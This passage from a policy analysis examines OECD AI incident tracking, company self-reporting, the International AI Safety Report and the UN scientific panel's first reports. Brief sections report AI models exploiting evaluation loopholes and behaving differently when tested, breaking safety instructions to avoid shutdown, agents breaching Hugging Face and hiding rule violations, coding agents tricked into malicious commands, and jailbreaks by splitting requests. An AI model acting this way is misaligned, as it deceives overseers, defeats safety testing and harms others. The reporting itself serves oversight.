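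Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of AI use, multiplied by the rate of harm per use and the share of harms that somebody reports. If use triples, the share reported stays the same and the number of recorded incidents doubles, the rate of harm per use has fallen by a third.

One entry can also stand for any number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described two harms, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them summarised large numbers of conversations or users. An official who compared only the number of entries would have learned little about how much the harm had grown.

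Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately, and not naming a trend when the data are too weak. When they tried this on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either, even though both are prominent in policy debates. Doing so would take surveys, or data from the companies whose systems people use, because better analysis of the same news reports will probably not be enough.

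The monitor is more reliable as a record of what the press covers. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some rise, some fall and others come and go. Assessors can also use individual entries as leads, or as evidence that a type of harm has occurred, after checking the articles behind them. They should not use the total number of entries as a measure of risk.

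### A common form for incident reports

Direct reports from victims, companies and regulators would fill some of the gaps. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a form for these reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 possible items from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept ten items that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others.

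Only seven of the 29 items are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. This makes sense if anybody should be able to report, since the victim of a fraudulent phone call may not know which model produced the voice. However, a regulator could not tell from reports containing only the compulsory items whether one company's model kept failing. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more items compulsory, which would help with that but make the reports less uniform.

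The form has no legal force unless a government adopts it, and the OECD is still developing the system for submitting reports to its monitor. Meanwhile, governments are writing their own rules. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring AI incident reports as of May 2026, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. Hoefer reports that in October the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a process.

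Perset and colleagues warned that aligning such systems later would be costly. They were right to press for early agreement, but a shared form is not enough, because none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. Even if every government used the OECD's form, the most informative reports might never reach the OECD.

### Rating AI against human abilities

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are meant to describe what AI can do in terms a non-specialist can follow. They cover nine abilities: using language, dealing with people, solving problems, being creative, thinking critically (including about one's own thinking), learning and remembering, seeing, handling objects, and controlling a robot. The OECD says the work took five years; 32 experts wrote the technical report, and another 25 reviewed it.

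Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers things AI has long been able to do, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The experts use formal tests, benchmarks and their own judgement to place the best systems on the scale. The OECD requires a system to "consistently and reliably" have most of the capabilities described at a level to reach it. GPT-4o and similar models scored 3 for language, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. They handled meaning well and could work with more than text, but they made things up and had little ability to learn as they went.

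Requiring reliable performance suits a ministry that wants to know whether AI could take over part of a job. The OECD (2026) used the indicators this way to compare how exposed different occupations are to AI. But reliability is the wrong standard for misuse, because a criminal who can try a hundred times needs a model to succeed only once. A modest rating for problem solving should therefore not reassure anyone defending a computer network.

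The larger problem is that the ratings are old. The OECD finalised the published ratings in November 2024, and called the indicators a beta version. The ratings are older than any of the models that Britain's institute has run through Zero Energy. Experts could still use the scale to rate new systems against the same descriptions and show how far AI had advanced. Without frequent new ratings, though, the indicators describe what AI could do in the past, and officials should not use the 2024 levels to judge what it can do now.

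### What companies report about themselves

The OECD asks companies what they do to prevent harm. In 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether they followed the code, and the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025.

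The framework is a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. Companies describe how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. They also answer questions about transparency, research and the wider benefits of their work. The OECD publishes the answers in full. It received 25 reports in 2025, and they varied a good deal in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's report at 23 pages and the Japanese company ABEJA's at ten.

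The OECD checks that a reporting organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat does not check whether the answers are true, and a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but somebody else would usually have to discover the problem first.

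Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, simplified the questionnaire and aimed it at a wider group. It distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications and those that use AI, so each can focus on the relevant questions. It adds questions about AI agents and combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes reports easier to compare. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to take part. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothing retailer Zalando and a preparatory school.

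Fewer had submitted reports by the autumn. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD originally asked for submissions for its next analysis by 1 September, but it now accepts them until 15 January 2027.

The tick-boxes do produce figures that were not available before. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Of these 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. These figures are useful signs of where practice is thin, but they are not estimates for the industry, because the organisations volunteered and careful ones are probably more willing to publish their procedures. Opening the questionnaire to retailers and schools also means that the share of organisations with some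 safeguard could rise because the mix of respondents changed, without any change at the companies that build advanced AI.

### Who decides, and who belongs

The OECD works by consensus, so its member governments must agree on its definitions. The secretariat took a first proposal to government delegates in November 2022. An expert group, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, worked on the text with those delegates, and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved it in March 2024. The deliberations took more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The need for consensus may explain why the definition of "serious" leaves so much for each country to decide.

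Governments settle the terms, which change slowly, but they do not approve the data in the same way. New entries appear in the monitor every day, each with a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. This division works well because staff can publish new information without negotiating over it. However, "according to the OECD" can refer either to a text that 38 governments accepted or to a paragraph that a language model wrote.

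The merger with the Global Partnership on AI increased the number of countries involved in decisions from the OECD's own 38 to 44. A committee of the OECD alone approved the definitions for incidents, so India, which belongs to the Partnership but not to the OECD, had no say in them. India did have a say in the incident reporting form, which is based on those definitions. The Partnership approved the form in December 2024, and two people from India are among the named contributors.

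Critics can still object that the OECD is a club of rich countries. The 44 countries involved make up less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members, and China is not among them. The four people who chaired the expert group on incidents all came from American or European institutions. The company questionnaire started as a request from seven wealthy democracies.

Defenders reply that the OECD's work reaches well beyond its membership. The OECD (2026) says it works with more than 100 countries. Its database of AI policies has material from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to its *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025). Brazilian experts contributed to the incident definitions before the merger, and the Indian company Infosys is among those that promised a report under the new questionnaire. The OECD also cooperates with the UN and has a seat on the Safety Report's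 advisory panel. The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* lists it as one of three candidates to host a separate report on extreme risks.

This evidence is a better answer to the complaint that the OECD's work reaches too few countries than to the complaint that too few countries control it. A government can submit its policies to the OECD's database, or send experts to a meeting, without having a vote on the definitions. A country outside the Partnership can therefore fairly doubt the legitimacy of those definitions, even if it finds them technically sound. Membership makes less difference to the incident data. An event in a non-member country can enter the monitor without that government's involvement if a news outlet reports it and Event Registry picks up the story.

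## Summarising the research on advanced AI: the International AI Safety Report

Test results, incident records and company questionnaires each cover one part of the subject, and few officials have time to read all the research behind them. The International AI Safety Report summarises that research and assesses what it shows overall. Governments asked for the report and can comment on drafts, but they don't approve the text.

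### Who writes it and who decides

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for producing the first report on those risks. The chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on content and wording. The UK government wanted the rules reviewed before the next report, but the second edition followed much the same procedure.

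Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of just over 30 people, most of them from universities and research organisations, then wrote the chapters. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The team combined the reviewed drafts and sent the result to an advisory panel, to industry and civil society organisations, and to a group of senior advisers that included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. The team considered all the comments and used those it thought appropriate.

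Governments take part through the advisory panel. Under the rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio counts 32 nominees, one each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, but it declined to back the 2026 edition and does not appear on that edition's list.

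Some nominees are academics, but in July 2025 the panel also included France's national AI coordinator and the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Officials from France and the European AI Office were already on the panel for the first full edition, as Bengio recorded in *International AI Safety Report* (2025). People from industry and government commented on drafts of that edition, so the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* goes too far in claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The commenters could not insist on changes, which is probably what the government meant.

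Companies' role in the report has grown. For the 2024 interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited companies to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent progress in AI and did research on its risks. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can correct technical errors that an outsider would miss, but they are commenting on an assessment of their own products. The edition lists the reviewers' names but not any changes they requested.

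The secretariat organises the reviews, collects the panel's comments and advises the chair on how to make the report useful to policymakers. For the 2026 edition it had nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The British institute's role is awkward because the evidence to be weighed in such a report includes the institute's own tests. The main safeguard is that the chair, rather than the secretariat, decides what goes in.

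Leaving the decision to one scientist saves a lot of time. The interim report came out six months after Bletchley, which would have been very hard if 30 governments had negotiated every line. But a government that has only nominated an adviser has not accepted the findings, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. PR Newswire carried a careful description from the launch, in which the report has the backing of a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. Shortening this to "30 countries agree" would overstate the governments' support.

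### What the writers can use as evidence

The rules allow sources that have not been through peer review, in which other specialists check a study before a journal publishes it, because the field moves too fast for the writers to wait. The writers must cite only "high-quality sources" and point out the limits of the evidence, but the rules do not define high quality, so the writers and the chair decide that too.

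The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, has 220 pages and 1,451 references. An asterisk marks references from AI companies, which helps readers see when a claim depends on a developer's account of its own product.

Some important claims depend on developers' own accounts. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice to make biological weapons. A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed studies would have had to leave this out. The accounts show that the companies were worried enough to act, but not whether the models would really have helped anyone, since the companies did the testing.

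The report also covers only published research, so it won't include a dangerous capability that a company has noticed and kept to itself. It says that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test the most advanced models, especially models that a company uses only internally.

### What the February 2026 edition found

The three parts of the 2026 edition cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them. The report describes capabilities as "jagged" because the best systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from simple errors in long tasks. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week, although in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI.

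The second part covers eight risks.

| Risk | What the writers concluded |
|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | The harm is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is |
| Manipulation | In experiments AI can change beliefs as effectively as human writers; real cases exist but are not yet widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
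| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions; it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles still stop an attacker |
| Unreliable systems | Developers can reduce the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes uses |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| Jobs | Overall employment shows no effect; demand for early-career workers has weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing |
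| Human autonomy | Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its output too readily |

The International AI Safety Report has much better evidence for some risks than for others. It calls the evidence robust for AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For risks that depend on future systems, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report makes these differences clear so that readers don't give every risk the same weight.

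The International AI Safety Report found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to handle more capable models. Most measures for managing risk remained voluntary. Attackers found it harder than before to get harmful answers from models, but could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The report favours several layers of safeguards, because any one of them can fail.

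The International AI Safety Report, which reviews many studies, found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore escape notice before release. This supports the advice to be cautious when an institute or other tester reports that a model failed to do something.

### How they word uncertainty and disagreement

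The executive summary expresses uncertainty in ordinary words such as "likely" and "plausible", without attaching probabilities. This makes it easy to read, but two officials may understand "likely" differently. In its vaguest passage, the summary describes it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, so the forecast is unlikely to be wrong but gives a ministry little to plan with.

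The body of the report presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Its sections also list evidence gaps, which research funders can use to decide where a new study would help most. Where experts disagree, the report aims to describe both positions. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others think automation could substantially reduce employment and wages.

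When members of the report's advisory panel disagree, the chair and secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish representative, used this right in the interim report of May 2024. He objected to the report's negative tone, not to a particular finding. The draft stated that the future of AI was not fixed, but Seoighe thought the wording could still leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He argued that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. The UK government published his objection under his name, in a paragraph in an appendix. A government in the IPCC could instead have held up the summary until the others changed the tone.

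He also asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. The later editions did so only in part. The 2026 edition has a section on manipulation and a long part on risk management, and its summary acknowledges the benefits of AI in healthcare, research and education. But it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio had promised in 2024 that the next report would include more on the environment, but only that edition did.

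The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still says that panel members have the right to record dissent. But the contents list of the report's 2026 edition has no section for differing views like the one in the interim report. The 2026 edition acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points", but an official who wants to know whether their country's nominee had reservations would have to ask the nominee.

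### How quickly a finding ages

A table in the 2026 edition lists things that, according to "most experts", general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. The report came out on 3 February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

On 21 July 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, that a longstanding open problem in mathematics had been solved. Solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for years is a very clear test of novel insight. The statement had held for less than six months after publication, and less than eight months after the evidence cut-off.

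The description was reasonable when it was written, because it matched the research published in 2025 and the heading above the table included the word "currently". But officials keep reading a report for a year or more, and statements about what AI cannot do are the kind most likely to become false in that time.

Figures go out of date more predictably. According to the same edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of the software tasks they could manage was doubling roughly every seven months. If that rate held, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in twelve months, from half an hour in late 2025 to more than an hour and a half by late 2026. Readers can update this figure themselves, but they could not have calculated the month in which AI solved an open problem.

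The edition's statement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control is harder to assess. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. People stopped those agents, and the Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so its statement may still be literally true. The Panel's threshold is lower, requiring only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Under either definition, an official who had read only the February report would have underestimated the risk by the autumn.

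### The Key Updates

The report's chair, Bengio, and its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, had already argued in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that a yearly report could not keep up. That month they also published the first Key Update, a shorter report on the most important changes since the last full edition.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) devoted the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* to capabilities and their implications for risk. They reported that the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. On a standard test of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 40% to over 60% in less than a year. However, they warned that models seemed to have memorised some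 of the programming test, since up to 35% of their output matched it word for word.

The second update, in November, covered safeguards and risk management, including new ways to train models to resist misuse and to monitor them after deployment.

The updates didn't use much fresher evidence than the full report. The exam scores in the October update dated from August, so they were about two months old, much like the newest evidence in the February edition. But the updates can shorten the wait for the next publication. If the newest evidence is two months old when published, it can be up to 14 months old by the time the next annual report comes out, but no more than six months old if something new is published every four months.

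So far nobody has kept to such a schedule. The first update came about nine months after the full report, and the second followed only weeks later. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, lists just those two, and there is no sign of another since the February edition. There therefore seems to be no published correction to the report's table of what AI cannot do. When a quick assessment of the Hugging Face breach was needed, the UN Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, provided it.

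Frequent updates cause problems for readers too. The October update put the length of programming tasks that AI could complete at over two hours, while the February edition put it at half an hour. The figures differ because the October one was for tasks that a system completes half the time, and the February one was for tasks it completes "reliably". An official who copied both numbers into a briefing without these conditions would have wrongly reported a decline in AI's abilities.

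### What it leaves out, and who will produce the next one

The Safety Report is a poor guide to whether a country should adopt AI in its hospitals or schools, because it mentions the benefits of AI but doesn't assess them in detail. It also makes no policy recommendations. This helps to keep governments with very different policies on the advisory panel, but ministers will need other advice on what to do.

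The report still covers only general-purpose AI, and since 2026 its focus on emerging risks has also excluded several harms that such AI already causes. Bengio and the writers chose this focus partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work. This division of labour is sensible but informal, and it depends on the UN Panel covering the topics they dropped.

The report has no permanent host either. After the first edition, the British government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they could settle on "a suitable long-term international home". It set no deadline, and no such home has been found. The arrangement has worked for two full editions, but the report belongs to the Crown, and the British government could end the arrangement if its priorities changed.

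There appears to be no public commitment to a date, budget or chair for a third edition of the Safety Report. The last published promise about the chair was that Bengio would continue for 2025, and he stayed on to finish the 2026 edition. The British government's web page for the 2025 report now directs readers to the report's own website for "future reports", which suggests that the government expects more of them. If the interval between editions stayed the same, the next would appear in early 2027, but a ministry planning work for that year should not make its timetable depend on it.

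## Assessing AI for all governments: the United Nations scientific panel

The UN Panel has to publish a report every year, whereas nobody has publicly promised another edition of the Safety Report. Resolution 79/325 made the Panel a standing body whose findings go to all 193 member states. The General Assembly did not set most of its working rules, so the Panel had to create them while writing its first report.

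### What the resolution requires and leaves open

According to the UN, the Panel must synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in its annual report. It may also write thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Everything the Panel writes must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The limit to non-military matters is not clear-cut, because an AI system that finds flaws in software is as useful to an army as to a criminal. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the Panel leaves out military applications but covers misuse by criminals and terrorists. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the co-chairs' first appearance before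 the Assembly.

Governments must approve the climate panel's summaries, but this text needs no approval from governments or the UN. The Panel states in its disclaimer that it had full discretion over the content.

The resolution contains no rules of procedure and no method for making them. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically expedient. Unlike the climate and biodiversity panels, the UN Panel has no plenary of member states to decide on procedure, so its 40 members had to work out for themselves what to do when they disagreed.

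An early draft of the resolution, from March 2025, called for "timely and responsive outputs". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a fixed schedule to achieve this, in which each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, and the annual report would build on them. Governments settled for one compulsory report a year and briefs as needed. This means less work for a small, part-time group, but it leaves the Panel to decide which events to respond to quickly.

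### How the UN chose the members

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. The criteria were expertise, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" for candidates whom governments had nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

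Eight members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have posts at universities in the United States, according to the biographies on its *Panel Members* page, but only two of them are on the Panel as Americans. The others include the members from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, sees this as an advantage because many members know more than one country well. She has a point, but a government that hopes the Panel will draw on research institutions in poorer countries should look at where the members work as well as where they come from.

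The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. Guterres answered that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The complaint was partly fair, because the criteria are public but don't explain why the reviewers preferred one well-qualified applicant to another.

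The same three bodies staff the Panel's secretariat. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to that office, because UN entities compete for money and mandates. They had hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, but got a mixture led by that office. The UN describes the secretariat's job as logistics, administration and any other substantive support the Panel requests, and says that it does not direct the scientific work.

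### Writing the report in four months

The members first met on 3 March 2026, and the report was due on 1 July. They set up seven working groups, and each member ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. To prevent overlap, all members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule and raised problems at a weekly plenary of the whole Panel, but had no extra say over the content.

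In April the members met in person in Madrid and agreed on the report's structure and scope. They also created an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The editorial group met every week to make urgent decisions about the text, and any member could attend. By then most members had two or three meetings a week, on top of their ordinary jobs.

At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said that the members had spent about a month and a half of the four months writing the report, and that its figures ran through May. Any member could challenge the wording of a passage, add evidence, or record that they could not support the passage.

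In Madrid the members had also discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion strongly enough to endanger the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. Any refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. None of the members refused to sign off.

This is a sensible rule, since a veto would have given the most stubborn of 40 people control over the text. The weak point is the threshold for including a claim. Bengio told the Assembly that the members sometimes kept to what "a sufficient majority" agreed on, but he didn't say how large a majority that was. The British delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The co-chairs answered neither question at the meeting, though they had invited delegations to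 send questions in writing.

The process also seems to have lacked a formal outside review like the Safety Report's. Bengio said the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The text shows some signs of haste. According to the executive summary, "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but it doesn't name a country. The economics chapter gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. An outside economist would probably have caught this. The error is small, but many officials read only the summary.

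### The floor of their concern

Ressa told the Assembly that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on it. She said that the need for consensus pulls them toward middle positions, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

This advice is useful for reading the warnings. If 40 people with different backgrounds accepted a claim that AI systems have violated safety instructions, an official can be fairly confident that it isn't one faction's opinion. But the need for agreement also removes hopeful claims. A member who expected AI to transform farming in Africa within five years would have had the same trouble getting that into the text. The report's caution therefore doesn't show that the situation is worse than the report describes.

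"Floor" is also too strong if it means that every member accepts every warning. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" at the launch, but the disclaimer refers only to a broad consensus. The disclaimer's wording is the more accurate one for officials to use when quoting the Panel.

### What the preliminary report found

Ressa summed up the findings in three points: progress is not slowing, power is becoming more concentrated, and nobody can guarantee control over the most advanced systems. The report covers much more, and the table gives one finding for each working group's subject.

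| Subject | A finding from the report |
|---|---|
| AI science | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease; it saved patients' sight because a care network could treat them |
| Economy | Forecasts range from less than 1% added to productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages |
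| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade as well as true ones |
| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes |
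| Governance and reliability | Companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most governments therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The Panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

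The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, but it does not conclude that people will lose control.

The Panel's wide remit is most valuable on questions that a report about emerging risks would leave out. For example, the Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems in mathematics, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring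 system reduced this harm. An education ministry could act on that result by buying tutoring software rather than general chatbots, although it is only one experiment in one subject.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the Panel's priorities in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the Panel's report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems in much less depth. This seems a little unfair, since the report has separate findings on languages, jobs, discrimination and children's rights. Their more serious complaint is that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because the evidence is strong or because an influential member works on it.

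Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who make them. Elsewhere, the Panel does name the companies that dominate the supply chain, and it points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

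### The evidence gap

Bengio told the Assembly that the evidence gap exists because studies take months or years to carry out and publish, and companies release systems to millions of users without waiting for them. Some of the evidence governments would like is missing from the Panel's report because it doesn't exist yet.

The delay matters more the faster AI improves. The Panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If researchers spent 18 months studying how AI agents affect the work of programmers, leading systems would, at that rate, be able to complete tasks between 6 and 23 times as long by the end of the study (2^(18/7) and 2^(18/4)). Even an excellent study could therefore describe technology that few programmers still use.

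Bengio suggested that governments choosing between acting early and waiting for proof should let the stakes guide them, as in other kinds of risk management. They could wait for better data on a mild harm, but not on a catastrophic one. This approach is reasonable, but it cannot settle disputes between people who start with different fears, because the evidence gap also makes it hard to know which harms could be catastrophic.

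Some of the missing evidence will not appear, however long governments wait, unless someone pays for the studies or obtains the data. At the launch, Ressa said most of the gaps concern access and standards. Developers can see how people use their systems, but everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. Researchers can't compare the energy and water use of AI systems because companies have no common way to report it. Studies of the economic effects concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so they may not apply where most of the world's workers live.

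The same shortage affects the Panel's own evidence. Tucker and colleagues say that the Panel warns against relying on companies' assessments of themselves, but bases its claims about capabilities on benchmarks and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them. This is somewhat exaggerated, since the charts of AI progress draw on Epoch AI and METR, research groups that do not build the leading models. The criticism better fits the Panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos, because many of the details, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, come from a programme that developers ran with their partners. The Panel could have marked such evidence, as the Safety Report does with asterisks.

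### A faster kind of assessment

In June, Ressa said the subjects under discussion for thematic briefs included the environment, child safety, and whether existing governance measures work. The Panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders were gathering in New York. It covered a different subject, the then-recent breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

In its announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and can produce agents that deliberately break safety rules and hide that they have done so. A company can fix poor security fairly quickly, but if training produces such goals, better security only limits the damage.

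The brief separates what happened at Hugging Face from what more capable agents might do, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. The announcement is less restrained and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". An official should cite the brief for the findings and treat that statement as the Panel's interpretation.

The Panel released the brief quickly, but as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments had to respond to the event that autumn, so an early, imperfect assessment was better than a polished one in May 2027. But the Panel's documents now differ in reliability, and readers have to check which kind they are reading.

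### Evidence for the Global Dialogue, without recommendations

The General Assembly gave the Panel and the Global Dialogue different jobs. The Panel sets out the evidence. At the Dialogue, governments discuss what to do about it with companies, researchers and civil society. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel released its report. Delegations had little time to read it, as South Korea's delegate had feared in June when he asked to see it early.

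Several governments had expected the Panel to recommend policies. Bengio told them that it would not, because doing so would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder to stick to the facts. He argued at the launch that the truth suffers when people mix it with preferences. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the Dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists, including the co-chairs, remain free outside the Panel to argue for policies. This answers the worry that scientists would have to stay silent, but governments may still fail to act. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules, so a government can hear the findings in Geneva or New York without acting on them.

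The Panel has not always limited itself to assessment. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is in effect a recommendation. It also wrote that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the Secretary-General, "may help" countries to pool resources. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* presents the fund as the Panel's own proposed response. That overstates the Panel's tentative wording, but the Panel would have been wiser to leave out a favourable mention of its host's project, or at least to compare it with alternatives.

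### Independence from governments and the UN

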